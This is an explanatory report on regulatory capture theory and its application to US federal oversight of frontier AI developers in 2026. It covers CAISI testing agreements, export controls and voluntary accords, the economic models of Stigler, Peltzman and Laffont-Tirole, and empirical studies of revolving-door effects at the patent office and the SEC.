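# Regulatory capture and the effectiveness of US federal oversight of frontier AI developers

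## Federal oversight of AI developers and the meaning of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence on policymakers produces policy that goes against the public interest. Scholars developed the idea by studying American railroads, airlines, trucking and broadcasting. In the past few years, legislators, journalists and technology executives have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) to make two opposite complaints. One is that the biggest AI companies will push for strict rules that keep smaller rivals out, and the other is that the same companies will ensure that hardly any rules exist.

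The debate centres on the US federal government because most of the leading AI companies are American and because a federal statute can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. People often conflate whether the government can oversee these companies at all with whether the companies' influence prevents it from doing so. The two questions need separate evidence because oversight can fail for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

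### The companies and the federal bodies with a hold on them

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though individual laws and bills set their own thresholds for which companies count. A House draft bill of June 2026 targeted top developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Most lists also include Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

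No federal statute regulates frontier models as such. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) found that Congress had enacted no law creating broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. A year later, a survey by the law firm Brooks Pierce, *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found no comprehensive law. By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

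The federal government therefore oversees AI developers mostly through laws that Congress wrote for other industries and purposes. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls this habit "regulatory debt". Congress can pass a statute, raise or cut an agency's funding, and summon executives to testify. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to foreigners. In June 2026 the department used them to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law across most of the economy. It can pursue a developer that misleads customers, including about safety, but it is not responsible for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The Defense Department is a large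 customer and can write conditions into its contracts. Courts hear challenges to agencies that overstep their statutes, as well as suits against developers, but only once somebody sues.

The White House directs agencies through executive orders, which can bind a private company only if a statute supports them. Recently it has relied on agreement with companies. On September 29, 2026, executives of major AI companies signed a voluntary accord calling for stronger internal controls and reviews of models. On that occasion, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Days later, President Trump announced a coordinating task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its leaders include the FTC chairman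 and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (Xinhua, 2026).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the nearest thing to a specialist overseer. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025 and pledged that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The president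 later ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains, and the centre officially became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most of its record uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, which remains more convenient.

CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before a model's release. It also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's directives. NIST's current description of the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, limits the tests to unclassified work on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical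 weapons. CAISI also compares American models with foreign ones and writes guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. CAISI asked for public comment on the draft in November 2026.

CAISI is also meant to serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The office that examines the models therefore also has to help the companies that make them. Elected officials and their appointees assigned it both jobs openly, so this arrangement is a poor example of capture on its own, but it still puts an examiner in an awkward position. The agreements are also voluntary, so a developer can legally decline to sign one.

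### What counts as capture

Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls regulatory capture a "much-abused" idea and asks for more rigour in its use. Carpenter and Moss (2014) make the most careful attempt at this in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as the result or process by which regulation, in law or in application, is consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

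*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, adapts earlier definitions of capture to AI. Its definition requires a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and industry influence on policymakers that produced that outcome. This is easier to apply to AI than Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires regulation to depart from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly," because AI has few rules so far. But it drops their explicit requirement of intent. A company that persuades officials of something it sincerely but wrongly believes might therefore meet Wei and colleagues' definition but not Carpenter and Moss's.

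Capture requires both industry influence over policy and a result that harms the public. Suppose CAISI drafts a test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, a developer's biologists point out that the draft mostly rewards reciting textbooks, and CAISI fixes it. Industry has influenced policy, but the public is better off, so this is not capture. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry influence is desirable because companies have technical knowledge that officials need. Now suppose Congress defines dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, training methods change, and within two years the law covers the wrong models. The rule is bad, but if nobody lobbied for the mistake, it is not capture. Or suppose companies spend heavily to fight an audit requirement and Congress passes it intact. The spending deserves attention, but this is not capture either, because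 the spending did not change the policy.

Decisions that suit an industry are harder to judge when the industry may never have asked for them. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. This kept stations scarce and so protected the existing ones, and later writers treated it as a classic case of capture. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that when Moss and a colleague, Jonathan Decker, re-examined the record, they found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had applied improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision, to hold down costs and keep reception good. People had misjudged the case for decades because they inferred capture from who gained.

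Reliance on industry information can also be mistaken for capture. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complex industries, where regulators may look partial to companies while honestly pursuing the public interest, because the companies have the specialist knowledge. The realistic alternatives, a ban or no regulation, are sometimes worse for the public. Frontier AI fits this description closely, so an official who defers to a developer's account of its own model may be captured or may have no other source of information.

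### Degrees and targets of capture

Carpenter and Moss argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less beneficial but still worth having. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency.

Their concluding chapter expresses this as a formula. Let B be the benefits of a rule, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the smallest net benefit at which the rule is still preferable to the alternative. An uncaptured rule is worth having when B − K ≥ η. Capture is strong when it pushes the net benefit below η (B − K − C < η), which happens when C exceeds C′ = B − K − η. Suppose an audit rule prevents 100 units of harm at a cost of 40, and η is zero, so C′ is 60. If lobbying weakens the audits and destroys 25 units of value, the public still gains 35, and capture is weak. If the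 largest companies reshape the rule so that only they can afford to comply, and the lost competition destroys 70 units of value, the public is 10 units worse off than with no rule, and capture is strong.

The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Opponents of a regulation often cite capture as grounds for abolishing it, but under weak capture the regulation still has value that would be lost. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. They attribute this partly to defences built into American regulation: public notice and comment on proposed rules, review by the courts, and cost-benefit analysis by a White House office. Their optimism may not carry over to frontier AI, because those defences mostly apply to formal rulemaking, and few of them cover a voluntary agreement or a private negotiation between a company and an official.

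The formula also gives an odd result where there is no regulation yet. If lobbying kills a good audit bill outright, the public loses all 60 units and ends at zero, the no-regulation baseline, which just barely counts as weak capture. Carpenter and Moss's term "corrosive capture" fits this case better. It means industry influence that makes regulation less robust than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. They contrast it with the older kind of capture, in which established firms acquire regulation as a barrier against newcomers, and they think the corrosive kind has been the more plausible worry for several decades. It also needs a different remedy, since removing a rule that industry has already weakened would reduce oversight further. One option is to replace the regulator, as the Interior Department did after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when it broke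 up the agency that had overseen offshore drilling.

Capture can also occur at different stages. An industry may shape the statute itself, so that even a conscientious agency has trouble applying it in the public interest, or it may win over the people who enforce a sound statute. Wei and colleagues distinguish between the content of policy, its enforcement, and the institutional structure around both. Because there is no federal frontier AI statute to enforce, the most likely targets at the federal level are the text of a future law, the design of whatever body would apply it, and the discretion officials now exercise under older laws.

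Carpenter and Moss also consider deregulation through elected officials less likely to be capture than deregulation that an agency starts by itself, because voters can approve or punish elected officials' decisions. A vice president who openly prefers cooperation to regulation is stating a policy that voters can judge. The companies' approval of that policy does not prove that it is bad or that they influenced it, though both may be true.

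### The standard of proof

A claim of capture, on the standard Carpenter and Moss propose, has to do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted with intent to bring about the move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

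Evidence that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator, or benefited from regulation, does not meet the requirement of action and intent. Carpenter and Moss's best illustration is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to be attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would, with age, become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected the railroads to do so.

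This standard is high, and they concede that it may lead them to miss real cases, though they think false diagnoses are far more common. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in The New Rambler, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes their admission, in a footnote, that probably no case meets it without controversy. They suggest that the closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air routes until deregulation, but even there the industry's causal role is hard to prove. Decades of research have not quite settled that case, so nobody should expect a clear verdict on AI policy that is a year or two old. The standard is more useful for sorting evidence. Lobbying totals are evidence of action, a leaked memo of intent, and a weakened clause of a change in policy. An argument that has only one of these supports only a modest conclusion.

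Identifying regulatory capture first requires defining the public interest, and experts disagree about what that is for AI. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts, none of whom then worked at a company developing general-purpose models, what regulation of such models should achieve. They got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, beneficial use in seven, transparency in four, innovation in three, competitiveness in two, and privacy in one. Some of these goals conflict. Someone who puts harm prevention first could see dropping a testing requirement as a retreat from the public interest, while someone who worries most about losing ground to China could see it as serving that interest. Analysts also disagree about whether regulation and innovation are at odds, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some consider the choice between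 them a false one.

In older industries, a statute often gives a first approximation of the public interest, because Congress has told the agency what to pursue and one can check whether the agency drifted. Frontier AI has no such statute, and executive policy has not been stable long enough to take its place. According to Legis1's summary of a July 2026 Congressional Research Service report, Executive Order 14409, signed that June, turned federal policy from general AI safety toward cybersecurity and national security. This is a shift from the goals of 2024, but whether it is also a shift away from the public interest depends on which administration judged that interest correctly.

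To be workable, a claim of regulatory capture should be conditional on a stated goal. Nearly everyone, including most people who oppose broad regulation, wants to prevent severe harm, such as a model helping with a biological attack. One can ask whether a given policy made such harm easier or harder to prevent, and whether companies pushed the policy in that direction. The finding would hold only for that goal. Someone who ranks innovation higher may accept all the facts and still deny that the policy harmed the public.

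### Six tests of effective oversight

Effective oversight needs a separate definition because an agency may be ineffective even if no one has captured it. Six tests cover most of the ways oversight can fail.

- Legal authority: can a federal body require a developer to do something, under a statute that courts will accept as covering the case?
- Access to information: can officials see unreleased models, test results and accounts of accidents without the developer's permission? California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, their written accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents such as stolen model weights. Those reports go to state officials.
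- Expertise: do the officials have the staff and equipment to check what a developer tells them, or must they take its word?
- Independence: can the body publish a finding that embarrasses a developer, or the administration, and keep its funding and leadership?
- Speed: can it act before the model in question is already in wide use, or obsolete?
- Consequences: does a developer that breaks a rule or a promise lose anything it would notice?

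Strength on one test does not make up for weakness on another. The export-control order of June 2026 was fast and had consequences the day it took effect. But the government was using an export law to control a model's release, and Tech Policy Press quoted the objection of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat: "No law. No process. No oversight." CAISI is nearly the reverse, with technical staff and a route to unreleased models but no power to hold one back.

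An agency can fail a test of effective oversight without having been captured. It may lack expertise because AI companies pay several times a government salary, or because they lobbied to keep its budget small. Only the lobbying would be evidence of capture, but the two cases look identical from outside.

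## Theories of why regulators come to serve the industries they regulate

A captured agency is hard to tell from an understaffed one without some idea of how capture happens. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have proposed several mechanisms since the 1950s. They disagree mostly about who initiates capture and whether it requires anyone to be dishonest.

### Agencies that decay and industries that buy

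The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that regulatory commissions have a life cycle. Public anger at an industry eventually forces a statute through Congress. The young commission is keen but inexperienced, and the companies have better lawyers. The reformers who won the statute move on to other causes, and Congress loses interest. The commission still needs political support, and the companies it regulates are almost the only ones still paying attention. By middle age it would rather settle matters with them than police them, and in old age it mainly protects the industry's existing arrangements.

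This decline can happen without any payments. If Bernstein was right, a new AI agency would be most independent in its first few years, and capture would become a concern when the public stopped following its work. The decline may be reversible, though. Weingast (1978) compared Bernstein's life cycle with a model in which producers dominate an agency only while no large group of voters rewards politicians on the issue. In that model, a captured agency can revive once voters start to care again.

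The Chicago economist George Stigler doubted that most agencies had ever started out serving the public. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Unlike a company, the state can coerce people, and Stigler listed four ways an industry can use that power. It can get a cash subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product (or promote products bought alongside it), or have the state fix prices.

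Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry, because cash subsidies attract new firms that then want a share. His example was the oil import quotas of the time. They cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But refiners would have had to split the cash with everyone who then opened a refinery. He also pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since it was created in 1938.

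Stigler argued that politicians give industries the regulation they want, even though consumers have far more votes, because learning about policies takes effort and each policy affects most voters only slightly. The oil quotas cost some 200 million Americans an average of about $25 each a year, too little to justify studying oil policy, let alone campaigning on it. A refiner with millions at stake would do both. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries faces ten well-funded efforts to elect somebody else and gets little credit from the public. Industries therefore provide the votes and resources that political parties need, and the parties give them favourable regulation in return.

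Stigler's evidence was mixed. He compared the weight limits that states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were trying to hold off competition from trucking. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads made longer hauls and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This fits his theory, but an honest official would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads. A second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, gave results that he described as not robust.

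Stigler did not think the biggest firms always win. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators, so they have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest 3.8 percent. People who cite Stigler to show that AI regulation must favour the largest firms tend to leave this out.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, explained why an industry usually gets only part of what it wants. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), a politician sets a regulated price p so as to maximise political support M. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers vote, and rises with the industry's profit π, because producers are grateful. The politician keeps raising the price until the support gained from extra profit just equals the support lost among consumers:

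M_π × π′(p) = −M_p

Here M_π is the support that an extra dollar of profit brings, π′(p) is the profit that a slightly higher price adds, and −M_p is the support that the higher price loses. At the price a monopolist would choose, profit is at its peak, so π′(p) is zero. The last small increase to that price would lose the politician support and bring none in return, so the politician sets a lower price. If price is replaced with the risk that an AI product imposes on the public, the same reasoning suggests that a frightening accident would make voters more sensitive to risk and leave the industry with less favorable regulation, even if its lobbying budget stayed the same.

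### Politicians who make threats

In Stigler's account, the industry approaches the politician, but Fred McChesney pointed out that politicians can also initiate the deal. His *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation* (1987) and a later book, *Money for Nothing*, argue that a politician can either create or extract "rent", meaning earnings beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. Politicians create rent by selling favours, and extract it by threatening to take away earnings a firm already has and then accepting payment to leave them alone. The Independent Institute's review of the book gives examples of these threats, such as forcing down prices in a regulated industry or withdrawing a licence to operate.

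Suppose a senator introduces a bill that would cost an AI developer $300 million. The developer would be willing to spend up to that amount to stop it. It spends $10 million on lobbyists and donations, and the bill dies. The public record looks the same as it would if the developer had bought lax policy. But if the senator never meant to pass the bill and introduced it to draw this spending, the developer was closer to a victim.

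### Moral allies and shared outlooks

Bruce Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission when he wrote *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He had gone into government some years earlier expecting to teach regulators economics, but many already knew quite a lot. He was more surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

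Yandle's explanation was a coalition between people who support a rule for moral reasons and people who profit from it. In his example, Baptists campaign to close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same law because it shuts their competitors for a day. The campaigners make the law respectable. Regulators are content too, because a simple, uniform rule is easy to enforce and leaves them fewer chances to make a mistake. Yandle thought such deals worked best when there was a real public concern to address.

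People who worry about catastrophic AI risk could support a rule on moral grounds while a large developer supports it for profit, much as Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday liquor sales. The rule might still prevent a disaster, so the developer's interest in it is only a reason to check its details for provisions that favour the developer.

The law professor James Kwak thought that regulators might also come to share an industry's worldview without noticing. His *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) argued that officials are more likely to accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circles. He drew on psychology and economics experiments. In one, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and the others then offered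 the stars more money in a bargaining game.

Experiments like this are very different from a bank examination, but Kwak also told a story from one. In 2010, staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he thought was on the bureau's team. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's existing federal regulator.

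Kwak expected these pressures to matter most where the issues are complex and the agency has little capacity to study them. Officials who oversee AI may have studied with the people who build the models, and may admire them. The same pressures could also help a safety campaigner whom officials admire. An official who agrees with a company may simply find its argument convincing, and Kwak conceded that it will usually be impossible to prove that these pressures decided an outcome.

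### A model of the official who can keep quiet

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published in a journal in 1991), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, treats regulatory capture as a problem of information. Its model consists of a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high but Congress does not, so a low-cost firm can pass for a high-cost one and collect generous terms it does not need. Congress pays the agency to investigate, and the agency sometimes learns the truth. It can then report what it found or claim that it found nothing, but it cannot forge evidence.

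When the truth would hurt the firm, the firm will pay for silence. Call the amount it would lose its stake, S. Payment need not be a bribe. Laffont and Tirole mention future jobs, friendships, help through elected officials, and simply not criticising the agency in public. These are inefficient ways to transfer value, because they carry legal risk and the official would often prefer cash. Let k be what the firm must spend to give the official something worth $1, and let R be the reward the official gets for reporting. To buy silence, the firm has to make up for the lost reward, which costs it k × R. Hiding therefore pays when S/k is greater than R, and Congress can keep the official honest only if

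R ≥ S/k

Suppose a test result would cost a developer $200 million if it came out, and each dollar the developer spends on side payments is worth only 25 cents to the official. The developer can then offer the official at most $50 million in value, so the reward for reporting the result must be at least $50 million. No civil servant gets a bonus that large, but in the model the reward is income for the agency, and in practice Congress can also reward or punish the agency through budgets, jurisdiction and embarrassing investigations. Still, the size of the figure suggests that changing something other than the reward would be easier.

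| Arrangement | Developer's stake | Cost of giving $1 of value | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200 million | $4 | $50 million |
| Lower stake | $80 million | $4 | $20 million |
| Costlier side deals | $200 million | $10 | $20 million |
| Second monitor with an even chance of exposing the result | $100 million (expected) | $4 | $25 million |

Laffont and Tirole mainly recommend reducing the firm's stake in capturing the regulator. In their model, Congress does this by giving the firm weaker incentives to cut costs, which leaves it less surplus to protect, and society accepts some inefficiency in exchange for honesty. An AI law might do this by responding to a bad test result with graduated restrictions instead of an outright ban on release. Waiting periods before officials can join a developer would make side deals costlier. Laffont and Tirole mention a second monitor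 only in a footnote, where they say that consumer groups that supply information and check the agency may help. The calculation in the table extends their model and assumes the developer cannot buy off the second monitor as well.

In the basic model, nobody pays a bribe if Congress sets the reward correctly. The threat of bribery still does damage, because Congress must distort its rules to prevent capture. The absence of scandals is therefore weak evidence that industry pressure does the public no harm.

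Laffont and Tirole also found that a group's power depends on what it wants as well as on how much it can spend. What an agency can offer a group is its ability to hide information from Congress, so groups that benefit from Congress's ignorance have more influence over the agency than groups that benefit from Congress knowing the truth. For example, a developer that wants an alarming test result kept quiet has a reason to offer something to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, while a campaign group that wants the result published has no such reason if CAISI would have reported it anyway.

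The model assumes that Congress wants to serve the public, which Laffont and Tirole call "clearly an oversimplification". It applies less well when elected officials themselves would prefer not to hear about a problem.

### Two opposite predictions for AI

Both popular complaints about AI companies, that they seek strict rules and that they seek weak ones, can follow from these theories. If every powerful industry tries to control entry, as Stigler thought, the leading developers should want strict rules, ideally a licence that newcomers struggle to get. They might also want curbs on models that anyone can download for free, much as butter producers wanted curbs on margarine. But rules cost the leading developers money too. If high costs already keep most rivals out, strict rules offer the leaders little extra protection, and they should use the same political advantages to get weak rules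 or none.

The case for the first prediction usually rests on compliance costs. Suppose a law costs every developer it covers $20 million a year in staff, audits and paperwork. That is 0.03 percent of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $68 billion, but 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million, which would probably put the smaller firm out of business. Something similar has happened in other industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's view that large drug companies handle the cost of proving new drugs safe and effective far better than small innovators do, and that the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

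However, a firm with $50 million in revenue and no other funding is not going to train a frontier model. A more realistic challenger might already spend $1 billion a year on AI development, so $20 million in compliance costs would add 2 percent to its budget. That increase is unlikely to deter an investor willing to put up $1 billion. The compliance-cost argument is therefore strong against a law that covers small firms but weak against one that covers only firms with enormous budgets.

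Delay could be a much bigger barrier. If the challenger had to wait six months for a licence while still paying for staff and computing, the wait would cost it $500 million, 25 times the annual compliance cost. An official with discretion over who gets a licence, and when, has roughly the power the Civil Aeronautics Board had over airlines.

Delay would hurt the incumbent as well. If licensing keeps rivals from taking 1 percent of the firm's $68 billion in annual revenue, it protects $680 million a year. But it could also hold up the firm's own new model. If a one-month delay puts a tenth of that month's revenue at risk, the firm could lose about $570 million. Even after that loss and $20 million for compliance, it would come out about $90 million ahead and should support licensing. A six-week delay would raise the loss to about $850 million, which is more than the protection is worth, so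 the firm should oppose licensing. Because a difference of two weeks reverses the theory's prediction, its implications for the AI industry as a whole are uncertain.

It is more informative to look at each provision separately. A large developer can be expected to accept requirements that cost it little or that it already meets, and to resist provisions that let officials delay a release or that expose it to large damages. It may also ask for federal regulation to escape something stricter. Kwak describes how Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank in the 1990s over its credit card late fees. During the case, the federal bank regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. This left the bank bound only by the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business because of the state's favourable rules. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court sided with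 the bank. A company that says it favours federal regulation of AI could be seeking a barrier to entry or a way to avoid regulation by California.

### Objections to capture theory

The most serious objection is that these theories can explain almost any outcome once it has happened. They can attribute a strict AI law to incumbents wanting to shut out rivals, a weak law to incumbents buying it, and a failed bill to incumbents killing it or its sponsor extorting them. Stigler called regulations that plainly hurt an industry exceptional and said that the same theory could explain them. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought the economists' version of capture was the most promising theory available but saw significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research offered as support for it. A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article listed overclaiming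 first among the article's five core weaknesses. Researchers can guard against this problem by stating in advance which provisions a company should support if the theory is right and what evidence would count against it.

Critics also complain that capture theory leaves out ideas and public pressure. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* notes that Yandle's original article doesn't mention voters, who are often moved by anger. Yandle did allow for the influence of ideas, and ended by crediting reform-minded officials such as Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, with making "a very great difference". Many officials and advisers in AI policy have strong convictions about catastrophic risk or competition with China, and some would hold those views even if no company had ever lobbied them.

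Some cases count against the theory. Part of Carpenter and Moss's book covers misdiagnosed capture and regulation that worked. Kwak notes that people often cite the Environmental Protection Agency as an agency that industry has not captured, perhaps because people who want to protect the environment go to work there. Airline deregulation is also hard to explain if the airlines controlled their regulator. Congress deregulated them in 1978, seven years after Stigler held up airline regulation as a model of what an industry can get from the state, and the Independent Institute's *Rethinking Regulatory Capture* counts Eastern, Braniff, Pan American and TWA among the victims.

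Yandle answered that rising energy prices, new aircraft and shifting populations had changed what the old rules were worth, and that published research had helped to expose their cost. This is plausible, but he too was explaining events after the fact. He did also name two likely candidates for future reform, energy regulation and the Postal Service's monopoly on letters. Congress removed price controls on natural gas at the wellhead a few years later, but the Postal Service kept its monopoly for decades.

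## What statistical studies of other regulated industries found

Economists and political scientists have tested parts of capture theory using lobbying reports, patent decisions, court dockets, bank ratings and federal payrolls. Their studies cover industries other than AI, mostly between the 1990s and the 2010s. The results vary considerably between agencies, and the differences suggest which kinds of official are likely to treat an industry leniently and why.

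### What a connection is worth

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the industry that government oversees. People with federal experience brought in 56 percent of US lobbying firms' revenue between 1998 and 2008. Clients might have been paying for these people's knowledge of how government works or for access to their former colleagues. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same people usually offer both.

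*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of lobbyists' connections from the value of their knowledge. It tracks the revenue of congressional staffers turned lobbyists when the senator they had once worked for left office. The departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about Senate procedure, so only the connection loses value. Revenue fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year for the median ex-staffer, compared with lobbyists whose former bosses in the same party and chamber had stayed. The drop came within six months, and revenue was still down 20 percent three years later. Lobbyists with ties to a senator on the Finance Committee lost 36 percent, while those whose senator sat on neither Finance nor Appropriations had no measurable loss.

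Only 88 lobbyists in the data lost a senator this way, and Blanes i Vidal and colleagues left out lobbyists who work in-house for a single company. They also had no direct evidence that clients got anything for their money. Clients evidently believe access is worth buying, but it may get them only a meeting.

### Officials and their future employers

Patent examiners decide whether an invention gets legal protection. Many leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications, where the pay is much higher. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms.

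The patent office is an unusually good place to study this because it assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann could also compare the same examiner's decisions across firms, and different examiners' decisions on the same firm. So the result can't be due simply to hiring firms filing better applications, or to departing examiners being more lenient with everyone, although they were slightly more lenient.

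Those checks don't rule out the possibility that examiners thought highly of certain firms, approved their work for that reason and later applied for jobs there. But examiners were also lenient, though less so, towards other firms in their eventual employer's ZIP code, firms where they had presumably hoped to work. They were more lenient in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and there is no obvious reason for their opinions of law firms to follow the business cycle. The patents also seem to have been of lower quality, since later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often.

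This is probably the strongest statistical evidence that the prospect of a job changes officials' decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding, or even a social norm, would produce the same pattern in the data as a corrupt bargain. They do not recommend a ban on such moves, which might discourage able people from joining the patent office.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, seem to behave differently. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced 336 of them through 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. It measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. About 31 percent of the lawyers later left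 for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. An increase from the median to the 75th percentile in a firm's specialisation in SEC defence was associated with 28 percent higher damages and a 7 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

The most likely reason is that defence firms want to hire lawyers who know how to win. Better lawyers may also win more and get better offers, although deHaan and colleagues tried to control for ability. They found some signs of weaker enforcement among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many SEC alumni. A bigger problem is that the SEC does not release data on targets it investigated but never charged, so a lawyer who dropped a case as a favour to a future employer would not appear in the study. Hayes (2015), in a published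 response, discussed how the paper measures career incentives and oversight. A later job is only a rough guide to what a lawyer hoped for years earlier.

The patent and SEC results are compatible. A patent examiner deals directly with the future employer, who wants the patent. An SEC lawyer's future employer usually has no stake in the case and can use it to judge the lawyer's skill.

Both studies infer people's career ambitions from the jobs they took later. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, looked for such ambitions among people still in government. Federal employees whose base salary reaches a set threshold may not lobby their former agency for a year after they leave. In payroll records covering 22 million employees, they found suspicious clusters of people earning just under the threshold at 35 agencies. They estimate that 31 percent of the relevant staff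 at those agencies were holding down their own pay to avoid the restriction, forgoing about $11,000 each. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and the cluster there appeared only after the exemption ended.

The same agencies imposed 51 percent fewer paperwork regulations than others, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues read as a sign of capture. This is much weaker evidence than the salary clusters, because whatever makes an agency's staff attractive to industry might also make it issue fewer rules, and fewer rules are not necessarily worse for the public. Estimates from their simulation of removing the one-year restriction vary. The 2023 version predicts a 1.3 percent rise in leniency, while Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a later summary, puts it at almost 3 percent. Both predict hardly any change in recruitment, which is some evidence against the worry that modest restrictions drive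 talent away.

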